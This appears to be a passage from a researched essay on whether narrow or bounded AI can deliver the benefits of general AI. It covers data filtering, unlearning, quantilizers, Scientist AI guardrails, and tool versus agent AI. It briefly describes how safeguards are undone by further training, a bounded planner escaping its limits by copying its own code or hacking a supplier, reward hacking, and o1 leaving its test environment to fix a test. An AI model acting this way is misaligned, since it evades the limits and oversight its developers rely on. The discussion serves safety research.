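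One of the proofs shows how breadth can matter within a subject. In 1900 David Hilbert asked for a procedure to decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, and since 1970 mathematicians have known that none exists. The same question for fractions stayed open until October. According to Leech and colleagues, the model's proof depends on two other new results from the same release, one about elliptic curves and one about modularity, a link between different parts of number theory. A tool limited to questions about algorithms would not have had those results.

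These results are all in mathematics, which looks like a good subject for a narrow system because computers can check formal proofs, the inputs are well defined, and centuries of worked examples exist. General models did what existing narrow provers had not, but this does not show that only a general model could. Nobody has published a comparison with an equally large model trained almost entirely on mathematics. The results are also consistent with Aguirre's position, since his "tools" include highly intelligent general systems that only answer questions, and a model can prove theorems without a login, an email account or permission to spend money.

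The value of the theorems is less clear. In August, *How much has discovery accelerated? (2026)* counted only three problems from several well-known lists that had been solved with AI that year, and warned that the value of AI's contributions to mathematics is hard to quantify. The autumn's results have made the count out of date, but the warning still applies. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but he writes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that he has "no doubt" that mathematicians who understood the ideas behind them would find new uses for them, some practical.

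### Diagnosing strange diseases

Medical diagnosis is one example with an obvious practical benefit. MAI-DxO is a diagnostic system from Microsoft in which a general language model plays a panel of doctors: one proposes diagnoses, another chooses tests, a third argues against the leading theory, and others watch the cost and look for mistakes. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) compared it with generalist physicians on simulated cases. Both started with little information and had to ask questions and order tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, while the physicians, who could consult reference materials, were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and the physicians scored 47%.

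A scan reader could not begin such a case, because at the start nobody knows whether the answer will come from a scan, a blood test or a question about recent travel, and the disease may belong to any branch of medicine. Most of MAI-DxO's ability seems to come from the general model inside it. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* reports that o3 was right 78.6% of the time by itself and up to 85.5% of the time as a panel in the 2025 version of MAI-DxO.

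The test was harder for the physicians than their usual work, because a generalist with a baffling patient normally calls a specialist, and journals publish these cases because they are unusual. The emergency cases are closer to ordinary practice, and the gap on those was 33 points instead of 47. A simulated patient also answers every question clearly and never refuses a test. The study is therefore strong evidence that broad medical knowledge helps with diagnosis, but weaker evidence about how many real patients would do better. MAI-DxO offers a single service, so a hospital could use it without giving anyone a general-purpose agent, though the model inside would still have all its other abilities.

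### Solving a problem and understanding it

In September 2026, before the largest batch of results, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to how AI companies were using famous problems as benchmarks. In their declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they accepted that AI can solve major problems but called solving them "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified for years, until a student could learn them from a textbook. That process does not happen when AI produces only a stream of verdicts on what is true or false.

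Gowers, a Fields medallist, gives an example of what people learn while trying to solve a problem. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and failed. While looking at the differences between successive cubes, he noticed that the differences of those differences formed a regular pattern. When a teacher later covered the subject, he understood it much better than he otherwise would have.

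Whether a task needs general capability depends on the standard the result has to meet, and the medallists are in effect proposing human understanding as the standard. A correct proof is enough to learn whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, but a 200-page proof that nobody has digested is only a start if the aim is for people to understand why. By that standard, counting the 32 solved problems overstates what mathematicians would have lost under a limit on AI.

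The medallists' goal may call for broader rather than narrower systems. A system that only checks or produces proofs is fairly narrow, but one that explains a proof well has to know what its readers already understand, which comparisons will help them and where they are likely to get lost. The medallists do not ask for less capable AI, and they expect that AI could enhance genuine study. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, would leave the explaining to people. He proposes that universities give a new and compelling explanation the sort of credit they have traditionally given a new proof.

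Other mathematicians dispute the standard. Gowers declined to sign because he thinks mathematicians want different things. Some solve problems to understand, while others, including him, seek understanding largely to solve problems. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that the meaning of understanding has changed before. Already, no one person can fully absorb the classification of finite simple groups, a proof spread over thousands of pages and several decades. He expects groups of mathematicians to interpret AI proofs in much the same way.

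Whether general AI is needed also depends on what else could do the work. Quanta Magazine's weekly column *Transformation* reported on November 20 that a human proof of the Riemann hypothesis had emerged while mathematicians were still checking the AI proof. If the human proof is sound and relied little on AI, people could have settled even this problem themselves. But they had been trying since 1859, and few of the other problems are likely to be this close to a human solution.

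The medallists suggest that other scientific and creative professions face the same conflict. That seems right for teaching and for research whose main product is insight, but it fits most medicine poorly. A patient with a rare infection wants the correct diagnosis whether or not the doctor learns anything, and would rightly be angry if the hospital had withheld a better system for the sake of the doctor's education. For such work, an objection about understanding hardly reduces the need for capability.

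### Which work loses most under a limit

Carlsmith is worried about powerful AI and sympathetic to specialisation, and he lists the benefits of both approaches. Developers can optimise a specialised system more heavily for its one function. For example, the camera and torch in an iPhone are worse than the best separate ones, a comparison he borrows from the researcher Ben Garfinkel. Human economies also benefit from the division of labour, and developers can shape an AI system to a task far more freely than an employer can shape a person. A specialised system is usually safer too. Carlsmith thinks a system skilled at a particular kind of science, but not at hacking, persuasion or military strategy, would be about as useful for curing cancer as a more general one.

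His first point in favour of generality is that employers prize broad skills in people such as chief executives, generals and flexible personal assistants. General systems also cope better when the work changes, so a factory need not buy new robots each time it redesigns a product. One general system can be cheaper to create and store than many specialised ones, which is why people carry an iPhone rather than a better camera. Separate systems are also hard to coordinate, whereas one assistant who handles email, travel and the diary knows that a cancelled flight means moving a meeting.

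El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite economic research suggesting that a firm has a strong incentive to buy a supplier when it cannot specify in a contract exactly what it needs. Instructions between specialised AI systems are a kind of contract, and they will tend to fail on work that is similarly hard to specify.

A limit on breadth would therefore do the least harm where the work is stable, frequent and easy to check, such as reading mammograms or copying invoices. Programming contests are an intermediate case, since specialist systems can do very well but may trail the newest general models. The losses would probably be largest where nobody knows in advance which field the answer will come from, as with a puzzling illness or a research problem that needs ideas from several subjects. The limit would also hamper work with few past examples and constantly changing demands, such as planning a railway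 or running a small company, and long projects whose parts depend closely on one another.

A limit on autonomy would affect different work. Carlsmith expects it to matter most where someone must pursue a goal through many steps in an unfamiliar setting, with little room for trial and error, as in launching a product or managing a series of experiments. Leaving such work to people would reduce the risks he describes but would also, he thinks, substantially limit what AI can do. The limit would hardly affect theorem proving, and a doctor could still order the tests that MAI-DxO suggests.

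His example of curing cancer is harder to classify. A scientist's assistant that reads the literature, writes analysis code and plans experiments already has several of the skills that make a general agent useful, and a system that programs well tends to have some skill at hacking. But Carlsmith warns that people have a poor record of predicting which abilities a task requires. They often assume that a machine must work as a person does. Predicting a protein's shape might once have seemed to require a brilliant general scientist, but narrow systems can now do it, and some work that now seems to need general capability may also turn out to have a narrow solution.

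## Designs that aim for just enough capability

Knowing that a task needs only a narrow system helps little if nobody can build one that works well. Many specialised products of 2026 still contain a general model with all its other abilities. Some researchers want to change this by controlling what a model knows. Others would let a model know a great deal but limit how hard it searches for ways to reach a goal, or give it no goals at all. The evidence is weaker for each successive approach. Researchers have trained and attacked models with limited knowledge, while the case for powerful systems without goals still rests almost entirely on theory.

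### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

The most direct way to keep a model from knowing how to make a biological weapon is to leave the relevant texts out of its training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* on language models with 6.9 billion parameters, training some on an ordinary collection of documents and others on a filtered version. They measured only proxy knowledge, meaning facts about virology and laboratory methods that are fairly harmless in themselves but that a weapon-maker would need.

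The filter has two stages. A simple program searches each document for terms on a blocklist, such as "pathogen", and accepts any document with fewer than two of them. More than 90% of documents pass. A small classifier then checks the rest and removes the ones that seem to contain the target knowledge. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as training. A stricter version skips the classifier and removes every document with two or more blocklist terms, which was 8% to 9% of documents.

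The filtered models learned little of the target knowledge. When they had to judge each answer separately, they did no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues had to adapt the standard test to measure this knowledge, because a model that always chooses the longest of the four answers gets 46% of the original questions right. The filtered models' scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

Their more important result is that the filtered models resisted relearning. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, can train it further on whatever they like. O'Brien and colleagues trained their own models on biology text for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by earlier methods.

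An attack of 10,000 steps is small in absolute terms. It took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone able to run 100 steps can easily run thousands more. They think the attacker's main obstacle is finding suitable text. Their attack used about 24,000 documents from a research project that spent over $200,000 on its data and tests, and a collection of truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

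Filtering also cannot stop a model from using information it is given. When the researchers gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, it did well. An agent with a search engine could therefore look up some of what it never learned, although a person could run the same search without the agent. O'Brien and colleagues see a possible use for this weakness. A company that keeps its model's parameters private could leave the dangerous material out of training, then let the model retrieve it from a database only for trusted users. The extra knowledge would be available to a vaccine researcher but not to a student writing an essay, which is close to what advocates of restraint want.

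O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as a willingness to help with harmful requests. When two other teams removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones. Filtering is probably a poor way to limit hacking skill too. If AISI is right that this skill comes mostly from general progress in programming and autonomy, a developer would have to remove programming material from the training data.

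The 6.9-billion-parameter models are also far weaker than current ones, and the tests covered only factual knowledge. A model that can prove new theorems may be able to infer some of what its training data omitted. O'Brien and colleagues leave the effect of scale to future research, so their evidence is good for small models but only suggestive for large ones.

### Removing knowledge afterwards

For a developer that already has a trained model, removing its dangerous knowledge, known as *unlearning*, would be cheaper than starting again. One of the best methods, circuit breaking, gives the model extra training that scrambles its internal activity whenever a dangerous topic comes up. In ordinary use it protects about as well as filtering, and it did slightly better in the multiple-choice tests.

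The protection is shallow, however. O'Brien and colleagues report that a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, consistently undo existing methods. A possible explanation, from earlier research they quote, is that extra training usually adds a thin "wrapper" around a model's abilities and leaves the abilities in place, so they come back quickly. Even harmless training can remove the wrapper. Circuit breaking soon stopped working when the team trained its models on Wikipedia articles. A hospital that adapted such a model to its own records could destroy the safeguard without knowing it.

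Circuit breaking covers one gap in filtering, because it made models resist answering even when given the relevant passage. Combining the two methods worked best across the attacks, but no combination withstood an attack that trained the model further and then gave it a helpful passage. Teaching models false biology in place of the missing facts often raised their scores on the dangerous topics, perhaps because the false texts still made the models more familiar with biology.

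### When a narrow skill needs broad training

Filtering removes one subject from a general model. Some developers want the opposite, a model with one skill and little else. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) found in *On the creation of narrow AI* that training on that skill alone, the obvious approach, can fail completely.

They used an artificial task based on parity, which is whether a set of bits (zeros and ones) contains an odd or even number of ones. Each input had 64 bits, plus four more that indicated which puzzle to solve. In each of four easy puzzles, the network had to find the parity of four particular bits and discover which four they were. In a hard puzzle, it had to find the parity of all 16 of those bits.

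Of 40 networks trained on the easy and hard puzzles together, 27 learned the hard one, most of them within 200 million examples, while none of the 40 trained on the hard puzzle alone had learned it after two billion.

The small groups are probably easier to find because there are only about 635,000 ways to choose four bits from 64, compared with about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. Once a network has found the four small groups, it only needs to combine their four answers. If it is trained only on the hard puzzle, finding 15 of the 16 bits doesn't improve its answers, because the parity of 15 random bits gives no information about the parity of all 16.

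Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and note that self-driving cars do not need to learn from a broad collection of text as language models do. Their experiment shows that broad training is sometimes necessary, but not that it often is. The breadth required was also modest, since the networks needed to train on four simpler puzzles of the same kind but not on unrelated subjects. A narrow mathematics model might similarly need arithmetic and logic but not poetry or tax law.

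### Cutting a general model down

Where broad training is necessary, a developer could train a general model first and then extract only the skill they need. In *pruning*, the developer deletes the parts of the network that seem to matter least for that skill, then retrains the rest. In *distillation*, the developer trains a smaller model to copy the larger one's outputs.

Pruning is harder when skills share the same parts of a network, as Michaud and colleagues often found in their parity networks. When they deleted as much as they could without losing the ability to solve one hard puzzle, a little retraining brought back some ability at another. In one example, they fixed this by adding a penalty that pushes whole groups of connections towards zero. After that, they could not recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning.

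They then pruned the language model Llama-3.2-1B to keep only its ability to predict Python code. Pruning and retraining needed much less data to reach a given level of accuracy than either distillation or training a small model from scratch. But after some retraining, deleting parts at random worked about as well as deleting the parts that had seemed least relevant to Python, which suggests that the model has no separate section for Python.

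The researchers did not test what else the pruned language models could still do. Their results are tentative evidence that pruning makes a model smaller with little loss of the wanted skill, but they are not yet evidence that it makes a language model narrow, which is what matters for safety.

Michaud and colleagues connect this to an unsettled question about intelligence. A general model may be a huge collection of separate circuits, each for a particular kind of task. If so, a developer should in principle be able to move the useful circuits into a smaller network. If a general model instead relies on one unified method of thinking, a narrow system may never match it, because the same method makes the general model good at Python and at everything else.

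### The least powerful genie

A model can know a great deal and still do little harm if it stops looking for better plans once it finds one that is good enough. Yudkowsky recommends this kind of restraint in his minimality principle, and *Summoning the Least Powerful Genie*, a 2015 blog post, suggests achieving it by penalizing the model for thinking.

Its example is a system that must plan how to collect 10,080 paperclips. Even with a fixed target, a system that maximizes its certainty of success never has a reason to stop. It could build elaborate sensors in case it has miscounted, make spare paperclips, or rewrite its own code to find better plans.

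The post instead gives the system the goal of minimising the computing time it takes to find a plan with at least a 90% chance of success. A separate AI, which only makes predictions, estimates that chance for each plan. The figures in this table are invented.

| Plan | Computing time to find it | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| Order 10,080 paperclips from one wholesaler | 2 seconds | 93% |
| Order 12,000 from three wholesalers and count them twice | 1 minute | 99% |
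| Build an automated factory with sensors and backup power | 5 hours | 99.99% |

A system that maximised its chance of success would keep thinking until it reached the factory plan. The penalised system stops at the first plan because it gains nothing from more certainty and is penalised for taking more time. The proposal also includes penalties for memory use and plan length. A cruder method needs no penalty. People run the system with very little computing power and add more only until it solves the problem.

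The writer and readers discussed several holes in the proposal. The quickest plan might be for the system to output its own code with the time limit removed and let the copy do the work. The writer hoped that penalising long plans, or hiding the code from the system, would make this harder. One reader asked why the plan that takes the least time to find should be the safest. The writer replied that a less powerful intelligence could also have found it, and that superhuman AI is frightening because it finds plans that people could not.

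That reply is less convincing now than it was in 2015. The proposal uses computing time as a measure of ability, but a modern model gains much of its ability in training and can then use it within seconds. If the model is already good at hacking, breaking into a wholesaler's ordering system may take less computing time than finding an honest supplier with enough stock, in which case a penalty on computing time would favour the break-in.

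Readers argued longest about the separate predictor, which has unlimited computing power. One feared that a superhuman predictor would seize the world's computers to improve its predictions. Others answered that a predictor without goals has no reason to do this, and that people already build such predictors.

The writer claimed only that the method would reduce the danger, and the post reports no experiments. The method would also make the system less useful. A plan that barely passes the 90% test fails one time in ten even if the predictor is right. Every task also needs a pass mark, so a doctor could ask for a treatment that is good enough but not for the best one available. Another reader doubted that a company able to build a more powerful system would settle for this one.

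### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, proposed a more exact form of restraint called a *quantilizer*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantilizer starts with the actions a person might take, each weighted by how likely a person is to take it. It ranks these actions by expected usefulness, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random according to the weights. With q = 0.01, it picks from the best 1% of ordinary behaviour, whereas a standard optimiser takes whichever action scores highest.

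One effective way for a system to reduce cancer rates is to cause more deaths from other diseases, since people who die early do not get cancer. An optimiser might choose this plan, but a quantilizer is unlikely to, because hardly any person would choose it and so it has a tiny weight. The same reasoning applies to handing the work to an unrestricted copy, provided that people rarely do such things.

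The design comes with a guarantee. Keeping only a fraction q of ordinary behaviour makes each remaining action at most 1/q times as likely as before, so expected harm cannot grow by more than that factor:

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ expected harm of ordinary behaviour ÷ q

Suppose one ordinary action in 1,000 causes a disaster, and each disaster is one unit of harm. Ordinary behaviour then has an expected harm of 0.001, and with q = 0.01 the bound on the quantilizer's expected harm is 0.001 ÷ 0.01 = 0.1. The quantilizer reaches this bound only if every disastrous action also looks extremely useful, so that disasters make up a tenth of the top 1%. If harm is unrelated to apparent usefulness, the expected harm stays at 0.001. An optimiser has no such bound, because the action it ranks highest may be one of the disasters.

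The table shows how the choice of q affects this example. For the last column, usefulness is spread evenly from 0 to 100.

| q | Greatest possible expected harm | Average usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary behaviour) | 0.001 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 95 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 99.5 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 99.95 |

Going from q = 0.1 to q = 0.01 adds less than five points of usefulness and multiplies the possible harm by ten, so a careful user would stop at 0.1. The user loses little by stopping there because the best action is only slightly better than many others. A quantilizer gives up far more usefulness when a single idea in a million is worth more than all the rest, as may happen in drug discovery, because it will almost never pick that idea.

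### What the bound assumes

The guarantee is useful only if someone knows that the ordinary behaviour behind it is safe on average. This is hardest to know for work that nobody has done before. With q = 0.01, an expected harm of 0.01 from that behaviour is enough to raise the bound to 1, which in this example rules out nothing.

The bound also covers only a single choice, and MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers behave poorly when they choose repeatedly. If a disaster requires two choices, quantilizing each one can multiply the disaster's probability by 100 × 100 = 10,000. A sequence that ordinary behaviour produces once in a million attempts could happen once in a hundred. A designer can avoid this by applying the method once to whole plans, but then has to know how safe people's whole plans are.

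In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) showed that a quantilizer gives the best guarantee if its measure of usefulness tends to overestimate how useful actions are. If the measure tends to underestimate this, either copying people or optimising outright gives a better guarantee.

In practice, a quantilizer would probably have to learn what ordinary behaviour is from examples, and the learned model would not match people's behaviour exactly. Suppose a careful engineer would never take a certain harmful action, but a model trained on her records gives it a 0.2% chance because the records contain too few examples to rule it out. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could take that action 20% of the time.

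Cohen, Bengio and colleagues found a similar problem with a common precaution in training language models, which is to penalise a model for straying too far from a trusted one (*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, 2024). They proved that this precaution becomes unreliable for advanced agents if the trusted model only predicts what a trustworthy person would do. The systems of 2024 were too weak to fail in exactly this way, but an experiment with a language model suggested that the problem could matter in practice.

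### Quantilizers in practice

Carey also tested quantilizers in three simple simulations, each with a misleading score. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forwards, but its score measured how far it leaned. A pure optimiser leaned forward and fell over. In another, a pinball player could earn endless points by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted as cheating.

The quantilizers got closer to the real goal than the optimisers in all three simulations. The hopping robot at q = 0.01 was the only case in which they clearly beat a system that just copied human players. In the other two simulations they did somewhat worse than that system. One of these was pinball, the only simulation in which the theoretical guarantee applied. The tests support the claim that mild optimisation is safer than full optimisation, but they give little reason to prefer mild optimisation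 to plain imitation.

Language-model developers already use a similar method called best-of-N. A model writes N answers, a second model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. The chance of returning any particular answer is at most N times the chance of writing it in one attempt, so best-of-100 has the same hundredfold limit as a quantilizer with q = 0.01. The scoring model is accurate for typical answers, but many attempts may include a strange one that it scores too highly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes this problem and proposes subtracting points from answers that look unusual.

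However, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of how models exploit flaws in their scores, concludes that milder optimisation does not fix an unreliable score. If a hospital scores its AI by how quickly patients go home, even a mild optimiser will send some of them home too early. There is also no established way to make a large neural network behave as a quantilizer. In a written discussion at Forethought, a researcher who works on the related idea of risk-averse AI called training quantilizers an open problem.

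### Predicting without pursuing goals

Quantilizers still pursue goals, though only mildly. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, is developing an alternative called the Scientist AI at his nonprofit LawZero. In a non-technical overview, LawZero argues that agency depends on intelligence, goals and the means to act. The Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals.

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that training today's assistants to please people teaches them to choose answers partly for their effects, which leads to flattery and unintended goals. A Scientist AI would instead try to describe the world accurately, regardless of how people used the description.

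In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues divide the system into a world model, which generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. They suggest that scientists could ask the system about hypotheses and experiments, safety researchers could use it when designing more powerful AI, and companies could use it to check their AI agents' actions in advance. For each action, the system would estimate the probability of harm, and ordinary software would block the action if that probability was too high.

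A forecast can change what it predicts, as when a confident election forecast persuades some people not to vote. A system that learned this might start choosing forecasts for their effects. Bengio and colleagues propose that it answer as if it did not exist or could not influence anything. The forecast would then describe an imaginary world without the system's influence, which seems a small drawback in most sciences but a larger one in politics or finance, where people react to forecasts.

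### The disinterested predictor

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) formalizes the central part of the 2025 proposal, which was a research plan without equations. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues call the predictor disinterested because it has no stake in what happens after it answers.

Suppose a web page in the training data claims that a certain herb cures malaria. An ordinary language model learns to produce more text like it. The new design would instead record that the claim appeared on a particular page on a particular date, which is true whether or not the herb works. "This herb cures malaria" becomes a separate statement, and the predictor has to estimate its probability from the rest of the data. The predictor could then learn that people lie, flatter and seek power without learning to do so itself.

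Developers must train the predictor without regard to the effects of its answers. If it forecasts that a bank will fail, and the forecast leads customers to rush to withdraw their money, the developers must not reward or penalise it for what happened. They may add the event to the data for a later training run, as another fact to explain. Finally, a guardrail checks each answer before release. It uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing the answer, rather than withholding it, would raise the odds of a specified harm, and blocks the answer if the increase is too large.

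The main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would still raise the odds of harm too much with the guardrail in place:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training begins, in any group of possible predictors that do similarly well on the training objective. C is the most by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. With the same R and a C of one billion, the bound would be 1, so it would provide no guarantee.

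Bengio and colleagues prove the inequality, but their argument that C and R are small is less formal. They consider only harms that require many coordinated errors or very large ones. Causing such a harm would typically require a predictor to rate a series of dangerous steps as safe, and random errors rarely produce that pattern. They expect C to be small because training never rewards a predictor for what its answers cause, so training could favour dangerous predictors only by accident. This seems plausible, but they give no measured value for either number.

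The wider safety argument, though not the inequality itself, also assumes that nobody has chosen the data or the starting assumptions to steer the predictor towards harm. Developers may find it hard to show that they have met such conditions. The paper admits that people could hardly verify from a predictor's answers that its training ignored consequences. It lists what a method for rewriting the training data must achieve but does not supply a finished one, and it reports no experiments.

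A network might also contain beliefs that do not appear in its output. The design requires the predictor to support its answers with explicit statements, each with a probability. This should make a hidden plan harder to maintain, though Bengio and colleagues accept that it solves only part of the problem.

The guarantee does not cover honest mistakes. If nothing in the data suggests that a new compound is poisonous, a perfectly honest predictor will approve it, and this is not a failure under the theorem. The guarantee does not cover misuse either, since a criminal could still ask the predictor for help. Filtering the training data addresses misuse but does little about unwanted goals, so a developer worried about both would need both methods. However, filtering would give the predictor less information about some of the harms that its guardrail is supposed to detect.

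The design would count as a tool in Aguirre's sense, but it doesn't limit the AI's breadth or intelligence, so people who object to any generally superhuman AI may not accept it.

A Scientist AI would be less useful mostly because it could not act. It could recommend an experiment, but people or other software would have to run it. *Satisf-AI*, a blog post that argues for getting the benefits of superintelligence from simpler tools, concedes that decision-making is the hardest area to serve without powerful agents. Withholding an answer, which the guardrail treats as the cautious choice, can also be unsafe. For example, a doctor with an unconscious patient may need to know within a minute whether two drugs interact. Bengio and colleagues say such cases need a separate analysis of when the predictor should answer.

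## Whether bounded systems stay bounded

The owners of an AI system can undo the limits its developers designed into it without anyone building a more capable model. They can do this by letting a system that used to advise them act for them, or by connecting it to other systems until the combination can do things that no part of it could do alone.

### Tool AI

Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) made the best-known early case for advanced AI that only advises. Karnofsky was helping to run the charity evaluator GiveWell at the time, and was assessing the institute where Yudkowsky worked, now called MIRI. He complained that its staff assumed advanced AI would be an agent and had hardly discussed the alternative.

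Karnofsky's example was Google Maps. It scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one, and the driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. The program has no goal that a misleading map would serve, so he saw no reason to expect it to trick the driver.

Karnofsky argued that tools and agents differ in only one step. Both use their data to calculate which action would most increase some measure. A tool then explains the result to the user, whereas an agent carries out the action. If programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, as they can in most software, they can leave out the execution. He thought this could work even for AI far more intelligent than people.

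Critics objected that a tool would have to act to gather data. Karnofsky replied that it could work with the data it had and recommend what else to collect. Over time, he said, people could drop a human check once experience had shown that the step worked as intended. That procedure is sensible, but it also gradually turns a tool into an agent. Others told him that somebody would build agents anyway to get ahead of rivals. He answered that the remedy was security measures to stop them, so even in his account, relying on tool AI may require somebody to police the building of agents.

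### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky replied the same year that the calculation step hides most of the difficulty. Google Maps searches a road network that people have already described. For harder problems, nobody can list the options in advance. Researchers took 15 years to prove that some positions of a Rubik's Cube need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that could solve every position in 20 or fewer. They succeeded by inventing new methods and writing new code. A tool that outdid them would have to do original research as part of its "calculation", which is much less constrained than comparing routes.

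The explanation step is also difficult. The chess computer Deep Blue chose a move by searching billions of possible sequences of moves, too many for anyone to read. If a tool proposed a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, doctors might have to trust its prediction that the protein would fold correctly. Designers could reward the system for explanations that people understand or like, but the system could then increase its reward by influencing people.

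Yudkowsky also doubted that most software only makes suggestions. A computer reallocates its memory without the user's approval, and a car applies stability control before the driver could respond. Programs wait for human input only where it is worth the delay.

None of this shows that tool AI is a bad idea, and Yudkowsky did not claim it was. He argued that building a safe one would take much the same expertise as building a safe agent. Karnofsky's separation of planning from acting still provides some protection, because a bad plan has no effect until somebody carries it out. But this protection depends on people recognising bad plans, which gets harder as the system's plans become better than their own.

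Today's models fit neither description exactly. Nobody wrote the scoring step inside a large neural network or can cleanly separate it out. But the execution step is still separate, because a model without a login can only produce text.

### Why agents may beat tools

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern argues that the separation between tool AIs and agent AIs will not last, because users want results and systems perform better when they can choose what to do.

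Part of the argument is about speed. Suppose a computer spends nine minutes on a task and a person spends one minute approving the result. If the computer becomes a hundred times faster, the task takes 1.09 minutes, and the person accounts for 92% of that time. Speeding up the computer further then barely shortens the task unless somebody removes the person. Under Amdahl's law, the slowest remaining step limits how much a process can gain from improving the others.

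Gwern's best example is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of programs. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the human players mainly picked among the program's suggestions. By about 2007, players increasingly lost because of their own mistakes, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square. People now contribute mostly by preparing openings before the game.

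A system learns faster if it can choose its own data. Suppose a plastic cracks above some temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and a system has to find that temperature to within about a degree. It needs roughly a thousand measurements if they are taken at random temperatures. If it can choose each temperature after seeing the previous result, it can halve the range every time and needs only ten.

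A system also does better when it can choose its computations, as when a network spends longer on the hard part of a sentence, and when it can choose its actions. AlphaGo, for example, first learned to predict human players' moves, then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself.

Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent can never do worse than the best tool. An agent can choose only to answer questions, so it can match the tool where actions are useless and beat it where they help. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. It also compares only performance, so an agent that does slightly better at the task but occasionally empties a bank account still counts as better, unless the performance measure includes such harm.

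A larger problem is how much the essay counts as agency. Many of its examples involve choices that never leave the computer:

| What the system chooses | Example | Power it needs over the outside world |
|---|---|---|
| Which parts of its input to work on | A translator returns to a difficult clause | None |
| Which data to learn from | An image classifier requests labels for the pictures it finds hardest | A way to ask |
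| Which moves to try in a simulation | AlphaGo plays itself | None |
| Which actions to try on real things | A robot arm learns to grip, or a shopping agent places orders | A great deal |

Only the last row breaks the bound Karnofsky proposed. Developers can therefore get many of the gains Gwern describes and still sell a tool. Gwern's argument is strongest for work that nobody can simulate well, such as running a company, where a system has to try things and see what happens.

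Large language models learned a great deal by predicting a fixed collection of text, without being able to act or choose their data, so passive training achieved more than the essay might suggest. But text describes people pursuing goals, and a model that predicts text well can imitate them. Gwern had thought the danger of agents emerging inside tools was mostly theoretical until GPT-3 turned out to play such roles well.

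Two other arguments suggest that tools may come to act as agents. *Tools want to become agents* supposes that somebody asks a tool for the best plan using all the resources available. Those resources include the AI system itself, which may be better than anyone else at carrying out the plan, so even a tool with no ambition could honestly answer "let me do it". *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a book about the dangers of superhuman AI, argues that training for effectiveness itself makes models behave more like agents. It cites an early case in which OpenAI's o1 left its test environment to fix a broken test.

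### Personal agents in 2026

Companies have since sold agents to the public on a large scale. OpenAI launched its personal agents, called Dots, for its more expensive plans in September 2026 and opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month on December 2, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026). A Dot can browse the web, send email and make purchases through the accounts its user connects. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on October 21 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Meta's rival agent, Muse, in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026).

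That is roughly one person in forty across the two countries, which is good evidence of demand but poor evidence that tools were insufficient. Somebody whose agent rebooks a cancelled flight saves some time, which is worth having, but she could have got the same seat by asking a chatbot for the best alternative and paying for it herself. The figure also counts accounts, and many of their owners may have tried Muse only once or never let it buy anything.

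To show that tools fall short, a researcher would have to compare the same model on the same tasks with and without a person approving each action, and find that approval made the results worse as well as slower, which counts of accounts cannot show.

Whether bounds last, though, may depend only on demand. Gwern's economic argument requires people to prefer agents, and convenience is a good enough reason for that preference. A limit that depends on millions of customers choosing the less convenient product will probably not hold, whatever the tool's merits.

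### Many services instead of one agent

Even if people want AI to do things for them, they may not need a single general agent to do them all. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed an alternative he called *comprehensive AI services*. He pointed out that buyers value AI for particular services, such as a translation, a diagnosis or a spacecraft design. Separate systems could provide these, each with a bounded task and bounded resources. Some might themselves be agents, but with limited jobs.

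The collection becomes general because one of its services develops new ones. When somebody has a task that no existing service covers, the development service trains a new system or combines existing ones. Rohin Shah, in a summary also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, concludes that the services can together perform any task, even though each is specialised.

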